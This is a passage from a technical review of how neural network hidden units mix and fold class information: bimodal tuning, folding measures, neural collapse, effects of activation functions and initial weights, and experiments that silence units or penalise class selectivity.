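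The prediction is less clear for a network like AlexNet, where much of the gain in separability comes after the intermediate rise in dimensionality. If the late layers produce this gain by folding, units with a gap around zero should remain common there. If they mainly merge variations within each class, bimodal tuning should decline as predicted. The measurements by Cohen and colleagues do not distinguish these possibilities because they describe whole populations, not the histograms of single units.

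A direct test would measure four things in every layer of the same network: held-out probe accuracy, linear dimensionality across all classes, intrinsic dimensionality within each class, and the share of units whose histogram for a class has a gap containing zero. It would also need an untrained copy of the network for comparison, because some of the expansion in dimensionality is present before training.

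### Neural collapse

In neural collapse, the extreme case of the compression described above, the last hidden layer's activations for each class gather near a single point. With k classes, the k points span at most k − 1 dimensions, or nine for a ten-class network. If the points are in general position, a linear readout can still separate every grouping of the classes.

The noise model of Recanatesi and colleagues shows how training could lead to such a state. If the hidden activations can take any value, the ones that minimise the average error are

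h* = (WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹Wᵀy

where W contains the output weights, I is the identity matrix and y is the target. The input appears in this formula only through its label. Every member of a class therefore has the same target and the same ideal hidden activations. A real network may not get there, because its earlier layers limit which activations it can produce, and ReLU activations cannot be negative. AlexNet's classes, with about 20 dimensions and a radius of 0.8 in the last layer, were far from collapsed.

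Collapse would remove the bimodal tuning that Keup and Helias predict. If all members of a class produce nearly the same activation in a unit, their preactivations cannot form one group well above zero and another below it. The preactivations may still vary if they are all negative, because the ReLU sets them to zero. They could form two peaks, but both would lie below zero and so would not indicate a fold.

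A unit can still respond to several classes after collapse. For example, a network might learn to sort red and blue circles and triangles into four classes, with one unit in the last hidden layer that has an activation of 1 for blue triangles and red circles and 0 for the other two classes. Each class histogram has a single peak, but the unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, with an interaction of −2. A unit can thus keep mixed selectivity in the neuroscientists' sense after it loses bimodal tuning. It is no longer mixed in Keup and Helias's sense, which requires a unit to respond to some members of a class and not to others.

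The number of peaks also depends on how the researcher defines the classes. Sorting the same activations by colour would give "blue" a histogram with two peaks, one for circles and one for triangles. A class histogram with two peaks in a late layer may therefore mean that the network distinguishes subclasses that the researcher's labels combine.

The dip statistic could miss the effect of collapse because it ignores scale. Two groups of responses at 0.99 and 1.01 have the same dip as two groups at −1 and 1. If some structure remains within a nearly collapsed class, the dip can stay large even though the gap between groups no longer matters to the readout. A study of late layers should also compare this gap with the distance between classes.

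### Counting folds along a straight line

The measure of folding that Lewandowski and colleagues introduced in 2025 uses only the on/off states of the hidden units. It writes a 1 for every unit with a positive activation and a 0 for every other unit, which gives each input a pattern of ones and zeros. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions at which they differ. For a straight line between two inputs, the folding value is

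χ = 1 − (greatest distance from the starting pattern) / (total number of switches)

χ is 0 if no unit ever switches back, because each switch then takes the pattern further from its start. It approaches 1 if units repeatedly switch on and off, because the total number of switches keeps growing while the greatest distance from the start does not.

In the three-cluster network, a line from x = −4 to x = 2 passes through five patterns in four steps:

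| x | h₁ | h₂ | g | Total switches so far | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The greatest distance is 3 and there are four switches, so χ = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The distance falls in the last step because g, which detects class B, switches off again.

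In the opposite direction, the distances are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 2, so χ = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Lewandowski, Pisoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exploiting Space Folding by Neural Networks* that the value can depend on the direction of travel, although a line with no folding in one direction has none in the other. They also extend the measure to other activation functions.

### Depth and generalisation

In 2025, Lewandowski and colleagues arranged 60 hidden units in two to ten layers and trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits. Folding increased with depth, with a correlation of 0.987 for the random seed with the best results. Only two of the five seeds they tried gave the desired accuracy, and even with the best seed the ten-layer network reached only about 85 percent accuracy.

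Part of the correlation is probably built into the measure, because a unit in the first hidden layer that switches along a straight line never switches back. These units make up half of a network with two layers of 30, but only a tenth of one with ten layers of six. Moving units out of the first layer therefore gives the network more chances to fold, whatever it has learned. Testing untrained networks with the same shapes would show how much of the increase is due to this.

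With 600 hidden units instead of 60, the folding values hardly changed, but the share of lines with some folding rose from 35 to 97 percent in networks with two hidden layers and from 44 to 99 percent in those with three.

The relationship between folding and generalisation is less certain. *The Space Between* summarises the earlier results as showing that folding increases with depth when generalisation error is low and decreases when the error is high. Networks that trained poorly had less folding, but the failure to train could explain both the low folding and the high error.

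In their 2026 paper, Lewandowski and colleagues measured folding in one network as it learned to sort images into 100 classes (CIFAR-100). The network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Folding was lowest at the random starting weights and rose along with validation accuracy, which reached about 50 percent. Many properties of a network change steadily during training, so this does not show that folding improves generalisation. *The Space Between* outlines a training method that penalises low folding values, which could test this better. If the penalty raised folding without improving accuracy on new data, folding would probably be a by-product of learning.

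### Folding values and bimodal tuning

Lewandowski and colleagues do not compare folding values with class histograms in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* or *Exploiting Space Folding by Neural Networks*. The small examples suggest that the two would often give different results for individual units. In the three-cluster network, h₂ folds the data and has a bimodal histogram for class A, but it switches only once. The unit g switches back, although each of its class histograms has one peak. The folding measure therefore detects a fold through its effect on the next layer.

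A network can also have a positive folding value without any bimodal histograms in its first hidden layer. The five units that separate the four-dimensional egg have single-peaked histograms for both classes. Suppose a second layer adds a unit active only for the yolk. Along a line from the white through the centre to the white on the other side, each of the five units switches once and the yolk unit switches twice. The total is seven switches and the greatest distance from the start is 6, so χ is 1/7, or about 0.14.

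In large trained networks, training might raise the folding values while it removes the second peak from the class histograms. Lewandowski and colleagues found that networks with almost no training error had more folding between members of the same class than between members of different classes. Neural collapse would produce this difference. If two members of a class have nearly the same pattern in the late layers, any late unit that switches along the line between them has to switch back before the line ends.

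## Random networks and networks trained on controlled tasks

A hidden layer with random weights already has nonlinear mixed selectivity and can make classes linearly separable, usually without bimodal tuning. How training changes this selectivity depends on the activation function, the initial weights, the tasks and the inputs. Equally accurate networks can therefore have hidden units with very different selectivity.

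### What random weights provide

Suppose a ReLU unit receives colour and shape, each coded as −1 or 1, through random weights w₁ and w₂, and has no bias. The two "same" stimuli give preactivations of w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂), and the two "different" stimuli give w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂). Since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, the interaction is

I = |w₁ + w₂| − |w₁ − w₂|

This is twice the smaller of the two weights in absolute value, so it is zero only if one of them is zero. Almost every random unit of this kind therefore has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

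If the weights are independent and Gaussian with the same variance, three such units make XOR linearly separable with probability 15/16. They fail only if the same variable has the larger weight in all three units, with the same sign. The interaction is then proportional to the other variable's effect across the units, so no linear readout can isolate it. With ten units, the probability of failure is 1 in 262,144.

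*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* points out that when a task depends on combinations of many variables, random networks would need many more neurons than necessary to represent those combinations fully. For example, three variables with ten values each have 1,000 combinations. If each unit responded to one randomly chosen combination, it would take about 7,500 units on average to cover them all.

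### Separability without bimodal tuning

A random unit's preactivation is a sum of many inputs with unrelated weights. Its histogram is close to Gaussian if no small group of inputs dominates the sum and the inputs are not too strongly dependent. More generally, projecting a data set onto most random directions gives a nearly Gaussian histogram if the points are all about equally far from their mean and most pairs of points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from it. Both conditions often hold approximately for high-dimensional data but often fail for low-dimensional data, which is why the stimuli in the cosine example had a bimodal histogram for any weights.

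A class made up of two separate groups can still produce a single-peaked histogram in a random unit. Suppose class A forms two clusters 10σ apart in a space of 100 dimensions, with class B halfway between them and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every dimension. A unit whose weights point along the line through the clusters has two widely separated peaks for class A. A random unit's weights are typically nearly perpendicular to that line, which shrinks the distance between the means of the two A clusters to about σ. Two equally large Gaussian groups merge into a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart, so only about 5 percent of random units have a bimodal histogram for A.

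A sufficiently wide random layer can still make the classes almost perfectly separable. In a typical unit, the preactivations for A have a standard deviation about 12 percent larger than those for B. The difference is larger in units that align more closely with the line and smaller in units that align less closely. A readout can combine these small differences by giving positive weights to the first group and negative weights to the second. With enough units, its accuracy approaches 99 percent, about as good as measuring each point's position along the line directly.

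Bimodal tuning is thus a sign of an efficient solution, though separability does not require it. A few well-placed units with two peaks can replace a very large number of random units with one peak. This fits the poker-hand experiment, where class histograms were close to Gaussian before training and developed several peaks during training.

### Sparse activity and generalisation

A random unit with a higher threshold responds to fewer stimuli. *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) examines how this affects a layer of randomly connected neurons. The share of active neurons determines the balance between discrimination, which requires different responses to similar inputs, and generalisation, which requires consistent responses to noisy versions of the same input.

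A calculation for on/off units illustrates the trade-off. Suppose two noisy presentations of the same stimulus give preactivations with a correlation of 0.9 across units, and changing one of the stimulus's two features lowers the correlation to 0.5. The table gives the share of units whose state differs, divided by the share that differs between two unrelated stimuli.

| Share of units active | Noisy repeat of a stimulus | One feature changed |
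|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.88 |

Sparser activity moves the responses to different stimuli further apart, but it also moves apart the responses to repeats of the same stimulus. The best level of sparseness therefore depends on the amount of noise and on the similarity between stimuli that need different labels.

*Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* applies the same reasoning to the fly brain, where about 2,000 Kenyon cells represent odours. If each odour activated a single cell, the fly could encode only about 2,000 odours, and would miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond. Overlapping responses also help the fly treat similar mixtures of odours alike. The review concludes that a sparse but not extremely sparse code may be a good compromise.

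Sparseness does not affect bimodal tuning, because a higher threshold leaves the shape of the class histogram unchanged. A sparse random unit may respond to only a few members of a class because those members lie in the tail of a single peak.

### What learning adds to a random model of the prefrontal cortex

Random weights can produce mixed selectivity, but they do not necessarily explain the mixed selectivity of real neurons. In *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017) compared a random network with recordings from monkeys performing the recognition and recall tasks described earlier. They kept 90 of 248 neurons, excluding those with too few trials or very low firing rates. They then used an analysis of variance to test each neuron for effects of the task type, the first object, the second object and their interactions.

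In the model, separate groups of input neurons represented each task type and each object in each position. Each model prefrontal neuron received connections from about a quarter of the input neurons, with random positive weights. Lindsay and colleagues matched the model's noise to the noise in the recordings, because noise can hide interactions.

The recorded neurons had significantly more mixed selectivity than the random model and were moderately specialised in a way the model did not reproduce. Adding Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, raised the model's mixed selectivity to the observed level. The model then also matched the recordings in noise, clustering and how responses varied across conditions. Of the two Hebbian rules tested, the simpler and more biologically plausible one fitted better.

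Strengthening individual inputs can increase a unit's response to a combination of them. For example, a ReLU unit might have weights of 1.2 for red, 0.8 for blue, 1.1 for triangles and 0.9 for circles. As in the model, its threshold is a fixed proportion of its total input weight, here one half, or 2. The unit responds with 0.3 to red triangles, 0.1 to red circles and 0 to both blue stimuli, so the interaction between color and shape is 0.2. Because red triangles activate the unit most, learning might add 0.5 to each of the weights for red and triangles. The threshold then rises to 2.5 and the response to red triangles to 0.8, while the other responses stay the same. The interaction is now 0.7, which is much easier to detect above the noise.

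The comparison shows that this random model is not enough to explain the prefrontal data, but it does not prove that Hebbian learning caused the difference. The model assumes that each input neuron represents a single variable. If the prefrontal cortex receives inputs that are already mixed, random connections might produce more mixing without further learning. Recordings throughout training would test the Hebbian explanation better, and Lindsay and colleagues predict how selectivity should change.

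### Tanh and ReLU units

In artificial networks, researchers can change one factor and keep the rest the same. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) changed the activation function in this way in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*. In their simplest task, the inputs came from four noisy clusters at random positions in a high-dimensional space, and the network had to assign two clusters to each of two classes. The classes were already linearly separable in the input, so the hidden layer did not need to transform the inputs nonlinearly to separate them.

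A linear readout could decode the classes well from both Tanh and ReLU networks, but their hidden units differed. Tanh units came to distinguish between the classes and ignore differences within them. Many ReLU units became selective for one of the two clusters within a class. During training, readouts for groupings that the network had not learned became more accurate with ReLU and less accurate with Tanh.

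The difference comes from the slope of the activation function. Alleman and colleagues write the change in a unit's input weights as

Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ is the centre of cluster i, εᵢ is the output error multiplied by the unit's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function at the unit's preactivation. Suppose two clusters of the same class have equal errors and give the unit preactivations of 2 and −0.5. A ReLU has slopes of 1 and 0 at these points, so only the first cluster affects the weights and the unit becomes more selective for it. Tanh has slopes of 0.07 and 0.79, so the second cluster has 11 times as much influence as the first. The unit therefore becomes less selective within the class.

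A control experiment confirmed that saturation at both ends is the important property. A ReLU with an upper limit of 1 gave almost the same results as Tanh, although it is still asymmetric around zero. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect.

Selectivity also depended on how the inputs were arranged. Alleman and colleagues gradually moved the clusters from random positions to the corners of a square, with each class on one diagonal, which is the XOR arrangement. With XOR, all units in both Tanh and ReLU networks became selective within classes. When the classes were even slightly easier to separate, Tanh units switched to distinguishing between classes, while ReLU units changed more gradually. More noise in the training inputs made Tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

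These results concern weights rather than class histograms, but they bear on bimodal tuning. A unit that responds strongly to one cluster of a class and weakly to the other has two peaks in its histogram for that class if the distance between the clusters exceeds the noise. XOR requires such units in both networks, which agrees with Keup and Helias. In the random arrangement, ReLU networks probably have them too, even though the task does not require them. Bimodal tuning in a trained ReLU network may therefore come from the way ReLU units learn rather than from a need to make the classes separable.

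The type of mixing can also depend on the activation function. In another experiment, the network had to assign two binary labels to the four clusters. Tanh units with output weights to both labels responded positively when both labels matched the signs of those weights, negatively when neither matched, and hardly at all when only one did. This is close to linear mixed selectivity. ReLU units with output weights to both labels responded mainly to the one cluster that matched on both, which is nonlinear mixed selectivity.

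Alleman and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on two sets of photographs, merging the ten image classes into five pairs so that each label contained two known subgroups. Tanh networks again represented more of the label structure and ReLU networks more of the input structure, although the size of the difference varied.

### Small and large initial weights

The size of a network's initial weights determines how much training needs to change the hidden layer. With large weights, the hidden layer already contains many random combinations of the inputs, so training can solve the task mostly by adjusting the readout. This is called "lazy" learning. With small weights, the hidden units develop structured responses that suit the task, which is called "rich" learning.

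*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The network received an image of a blurred spot and a signal indicating the context. The correct answer depended on the spot's horizontal position in context A and its vertical position in context B.

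| | Small initial weights (rich) | Large initial weights (lazy) |
|---|---|---|
| Components that explain 95% of the variance | 6 | 9 |
| Components needed for full performance | 3 | 8 |
| Speed of learning | Slower | Up to 10 times faster |
| Tolerance of noisy inputs | Higher | Lower |
| Hidden representation | Mostly the relevant position | Both positions in both contexts |

In the rich networks, which started with small weights, up to about 60 percent of hidden units were active in only one context. About 35 percent of the active units responded in both contexts and followed a single compromise boundary that ignored the context. The lazy networks had more varied selectivity. Adding a penalty on large weights to a network with large initial weights produced the same kind of solution as in the rich networks, so the result does not depend on the initial weights alone.

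The task-specific units work as gates. Their weights from the two context signals have opposite signs, so the ReLU sets their output to zero in one context. For example, a unit might have a weight of 1 for horizontal position, which ranges from −1 to 1, and weights of 2 and −2 for contexts A and B. Its preactivation is between 1 and 3 in context A and between −3 and −1 in context B, so it passes on the horizontal position in A and outputs zero in B. This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, because the effect of position depends on the context. It is much more orderly than random mixing, since the network has one group of units for each context.

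For each of the two answers, such a unit's histogram has two peaks, with zero in the gap between them. This looks like the bimodal tuning that Keup and Helias predict, except that neither class lies at the folding edge. The gap separates contexts instead of containing another class. A random unit could have the same gap before training if its context weights happened to be large and of opposite signs, so an untrained control is necessary here too.

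Flesch and colleagues found a similar division in recordings from one monkey performing an equivalent task with colour and motion. About 65 percent of its responsive neurons were selective for colour in the colour task or motion in the motion task, with a strong bias towards colour. A second monkey's neurons encoded mainly colour. The recordings provide some support for gating in the brain, but mainly from one animal.

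### Learning several labels at once

A network may also learn several labels for each input, such as its colour and shape. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that this can produce abstract representations, in which changing one variable moves the activity in the same direction whatever the values of the others.

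The parallelism score measures this property as the average cosine of the angle between these directions. In the earlier example with three neurons responding as c, s and ε·cs, changing the colour moves the activity by (1, 0, 0) for circles and (1, 0, ε) for triangles. The score for colour is therefore 1/√(1 + ε²), which is 0.71 for ε = 1 and 0.98 for ε = 0.2. If each of the four stimuli activates a different neuron, the score is 0, although a linear readout can decode both variables perfectly.

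Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, prove that certain networks must have a score of 1 at their best solution. The proof, whose first version appeared in 2025, covers networks with one hidden layer that minimise

squared output error + λ₁ × (squared input weights and biases) + λ₂ × (squared output weights)

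where λ₁ and λ₂ are small positive constants. The main conditions for the ReLU version are:

- The outputs are binary labels, and every combination of labels is equally common.
- The hidden layer has at least two units per label.
- Inputs with different label combinations are uncorrelated, or vary at least as much in the directions that correspond to the labels as in any other direction.

At every global minimum, each active hidden unit then responds to only one label. Its preactivation has the form

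α(1 + v) or α(1 − v)

where v is the value of that label, −1 or 1, and α is a positive number that can differ between units. The preactivation is therefore 2α for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half. For colour and shape, the hidden units form four groups, which respond to red, blue, triangles and circles. All of them have pure selectivity.

This solution can have a lower dimensionality than the inputs. Four uncorrelated inputs form a tetrahedron, so a linear readout could decode XOR from them. The four groups of hidden units place the same stimuli at the corners of a parallelogram, from which no linear readout can decode XOR, a distinction the network's labels did not require.

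No preactivation at this optimum is negative, so the ReLU leaves the training data unchanged. Many inputs lie exactly on a folding edge, but none are folded, which makes sense because the labels were already linearly separable. Still, half of the units have two peaks in their histogram for a given label. For example, a unit that responds to triangles has a preactivation of 2α for red triangles and 0 for red circles. Its dip for the class "red" is 0.25, the largest possible value, although it neither folds the data nor helps identify red objects. When a network learns several labels, a unit's large dip for one label may simply mean that the unit represents a different label.

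In simulations, gradient descent reached the predicted solution and the parallelism score approached 1. The proof does not apply if the inputs vary more with the XOR of colour and shape than with colour or shape alone. Wang and colleagues extend the result on abstract representations to two families of activation functions, one of which includes Tanh, in the limit of very wide layers.

The penalty on weights most likely explains why the proof by Wang and colleagues seems to conflict with the finding by Alleman and colleagues that ReLU units retain much of the input structure. Wang and colleagues describe the solution that minimizes the total loss, including this penalty, while the learning rule that Alleman and colleagues analyse has no such term. A network can classify perfectly long before its weights reach that minimum. The effect of the weight penalty in the experiments by Flesch and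 colleagues supports this explanation, although their task was different.

### Why the range of the inputs matters

A network can represent colour and shape in separate units or rotate them into two mixtures. The two solutions can be equally good in a linear network. With ReLU units, activations cannot be negative, which can make one solution more efficient than the other.

Suppose two variables, a and b, each have a mean of zero. A pure code uses the activations a + 1 and b + 1. A mixed code uses (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, each plus the smallest constant that prevents negative values. A readout can recover a and b from either code with equally large weights. The codes differ in activity, measured here as the sum of the two units' mean squared activations.

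| Stimuli (a, b) | Correlation of a and b | Activity, pure code | Activity, mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), equally common | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, with a = b in 90% of cases | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally common | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the first two cases, a and b can both reach their extremes together. A mixed unit then has a wide range and needs a large constant to stay above zero, so the pure code is more efficient. This holds even when the variables are strongly correlated, because all four combinations of extremes still occur. In the last case, the extremes never coincide, so the mixed code is more efficient even though the variables are uncorrelated.

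*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell et al., 2024) argues more generally that the range of the variables determines whether units mix them. Leaving some combinations of stimuli out of an experiment may therefore change whether units mix the variables. The mixing in this example is linear, so it reduces activity without making any new grouping separable.

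### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, units also receive their own layer's activity from the previous time step. The simplest version for studying mixed selectivity is a reservoir, which has fixed random recurrent connections and a trained readout. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* compares such a model with neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. Most of the model's units were selective for the phase of the task, the choice, the stage of the trial and the interactions between them. Many of the real neurons were selective for single variables, fewer for two-way interactions and fewer still for three-way interactions.

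These simulations had no noise. When the researchers added noise to the inputs, all types of selectivity became less common, and the more complex types declined fastest. Performance fell along with mixed selectivity. This helps reconcile the model with the work of Lindsay and colleagues, whose random network had too little mixed selectivity rather than too much. Their network had as much noise as the recorded neurons, so we can learn little from the share of mixed units in a random model unless its noise level matches that of the neurons.

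Training can make mixing in recurrent networks more orderly. Flesch and colleagues added recurrent connections to their gating model and found that it could gradually filter out irrelevant information. Its units accumulate evidence about both colour and motion, but more slowly for whichever is irrelevant. The same population can therefore encode both features early in a trial and mainly the relevant one later, as in the monkey recordings. A measurement at a single moment could miss this change.

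### Different units at the same accuracy

These experiments make it possible to say which kinds of unit to expect when networks perform their task equally well.

| Conditions | Typical selectivity | Distinct groups of units? |
|---|---|---|
| Wide random layer, or large initial weights | Nonlinear mixed, varied | Not expected |
| Small initial weights, relevant feature depends on context | Nonlinear mixed, context with relevant feature | Yes, by context |
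| ReLU, several labels, weight penalty, suitable inputs | Pure | Yes, two per label |
| ReLU, linearly separable classes, no weight penalty | Partly selective for single clusters within a class | Partly, by input cluster |
| Tanh, linearly separable classes | Follows the labels | Often, by output weights |
| XOR of two variables | Some units must be nonlinear mixed | Depends on training |

The context-dependent task produces groups of mixed units, and learning several labels can produce groups of pure units, so clustering alone does not show whether a layer's units have mixed or pure selectivity.

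Only the last row follows from linear separability alone, and it applies to the layer that feeds the readout. The two-context task also requires some nonlinear mixing, but that mixing can be random or organised into groups. In the other cases, a readout could solve the task with several kinds of hidden unit, and the activation function, initial weights and weight penalty influence which kind develops. Anyone explaining mixed selectivity in a trained network should therefore first check whether the layer's inputs were already linearly separable. If they were, the network did not need the mixing to separate its classes, though the mixing may still be useful.

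## Experiments that silence units or train against selectivity

Equally accurate networks can have very different hidden units, so finding a property in a trained network does not show that the network needs it. Researchers test this more directly by silencing units to see whether the trained network depends on them, or by penalizing a property during training to see whether a network can learn the task without it. Most of these experiments concern class selectivity, a unit's preference for one class. They show that image classifiers can do without much of it, but they do not test bimodal tuning.

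### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured class selectivity with an index modelled on ones from neuroscience:

index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit has the same mean for every class and 1 if it responds to only one class.

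The table shows the index for the hidden units of the earlier XOR network, h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), and for an invented third unit.

| Unit | Activations for "same" | Activations for "different" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Invented unit | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

h₂ gets the highest possible score for "same", although it responds to only one of the two "same" inputs. The invented unit responds equally to both and gets the same score. An index built from class means is therefore blind to bimodal tuning. A high index does not rule out mixed selectivity either, since h₂ mixes x and y nonlinearly.

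Morcos and colleagues repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. This measure reverses the order of the two XOR units. The activation of h₁ identifies the class of every input, so it provides 1 bit, while h₂ provides only 0.31 bits. But h₂ is the unit that folds the data, so high mutual information does not indicate folding.

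### Silencing class-selective units

Morcos and colleagues studied three ReLU networks. A fully connected one learned to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, a convolutional one with 11 layers learned CIFAR-10, and a residual one with 50 layers learned ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they treated each feature map, the responses of one filter at every position in the image, as a unit. They silenced one unit at a time and compared the resulting drop in performance with the unit's selectivity index.

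In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so silencing selective units tended to do less damage than silencing others. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the rest. Mutual information gave similar results.

Part of the negative correlation could come from comparing units in different layers, because selectivity increased with depth while silencing did more damage in early layers. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and they found no relationship in later layers. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) warns against ranking units from several layers together, because removing the least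 selective ones can remove generic early features that later layers need. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) interprets that study's results for groups of units as evidence that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is silenced, but found that it does predict large losses in particular classes. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Silencing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced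 accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

The two findings are compatible because a fall of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, more than half of the units caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether removing a single unit has a different effect from removing a random direction in activation space. They randomly rotated a layer's activations, removed one of the new directions, and rotated the activations back. This did less damage to particular classes than silencing a real unit. The units therefore have a role that can't be inferred from the arrangement of points in activation space, which rotation leaves unchanged.

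The size of a unit's weights predicted both the overall loss and the largest loss in a single class. This is another reason to control for weight size when silencing units with large and small dips, as in the poker-hand experiment.

Studies from 2026 extend these results to other kinds of network. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silenced 26 units specific to classical music and jazz in an audio model. This affected the classification of musical genres, while silencing random units had no effect. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) silenced the 28 units of a language model, about 0.006 percent of the total, whose impact scores differed most between examples of a target task and random inputs. Performance fell by 17.8 percent. Silencing 28 random units, or the 28 with the highest average impact, made almost no difference. Because the units were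 selected for both selectivity and impact, the experiment doesn't test selectivity alone.

Selectivity can also be misleading about which classes depend on a unit. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) removed class-correlated activation patterns from a vision transformer, an image model built from the same kind of layers as a language model. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt other classes more than the correlated class, perhaps because the patterns inhibit responses. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found that restoring only the 36 units selective for speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, did not improve the network's reconstructions.

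These newer results support Zhou and colleagues' view that some selective units matter for particular tasks or classes. They do not overturn Morcos and colleagues' finding, which concerned average performance. They also add cases where a researcher relying on selectivity alone would have picked the wrong units or the wrong class.

### Why silencing does not measure folding

The XOR network calculates h₁ − 2h₂ and answers "different" if the result is above 0.5. Silencing h₂, the unit that folds the data, leaves h₁, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs. The network then misclassifies only (1, 1), so 75 percent of its answers are correct. Silencing h₁, which does not fold the data, leaves −2h₂, which is never above 0.5, so the network always answers "same" and is right 50 percent of the time.

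The non-folding unit therefore appears more important. But this depends on how the unit is silenced and whether the rest of the network can adjust:

| Unit removed | Set to zero | Set to its average | Set to zero, readout refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (folds nothing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| h₂ (folds the data) | 75% | 25% | 75% |

Replacing h₂ with its average of 0.25 puts both "different" inputs exactly on the threshold, so tiny changes could alter the 25 percent figure. Still, the order of the two units reverses. Refitting the readout makes them equally important, because neither unit can solve XOR alone. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to −1 is enough to restore 75 percent accuracy after h₁ is removed.

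The replacement value also matters in real networks. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. They note that a replacement value the unit rarely produces could itself disrupt the network. This is a particular problem for bimodal tuning, because the average activation of a bimodal unit may be one that no input produces. For example, h₂ only takes the values 0 and 1, so no input produces its average.

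Another problem is that several units may do the same job, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*. If the XOR network had five copies of h₂, each with a fifth of the original output weight, silencing any one copy would leave all four answers correct, even though the network cannot solve XOR without the fold they share. Silencing a group of units helps only if the group includes enough of the copies.

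Retraining after silencing would show whether other units can take over. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses a version of this test by setting the largest weights to zero, holding them there and retraining the others. The accuracy after retraining indicates how replaceable the removed weights were. In the XOR network, however, accuracy would be at most 75 percent after removing either hidden unit and retraining, so even this test would not identify the folding unit.

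### Training against class selectivity

Silencing also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding the index to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean index

A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For each setting, 20 networks were trained from different random starting points. The selectivity index was averaged within each layer and then across all layers except the output layer.

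| Network and data set | Reduction in mean index | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times (0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | About 3 times (0.35 to 0.12) | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | About −2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5 points |
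| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | About −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. ResNet18's accuracy fell at even the smallest reward tested, and a large reward reduced it to about 25 percent. In ResNet20, rewarding selectivity also left many units permanently inactive, but using an activation function that prevented this did not restore accuracy.

A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for its most class-selective directions. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the penalty also reduced selectivity along these directions, which suggests that the selectivity had not simply moved. In those two layers, the highest selectivity they could find hardly changed.

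Some selectivity has to remain in the last hidden layer, because a linear readout cannot separate two classes if every unit has the same mean activation for both. But the difference between the means can be small if the readout weights are large.

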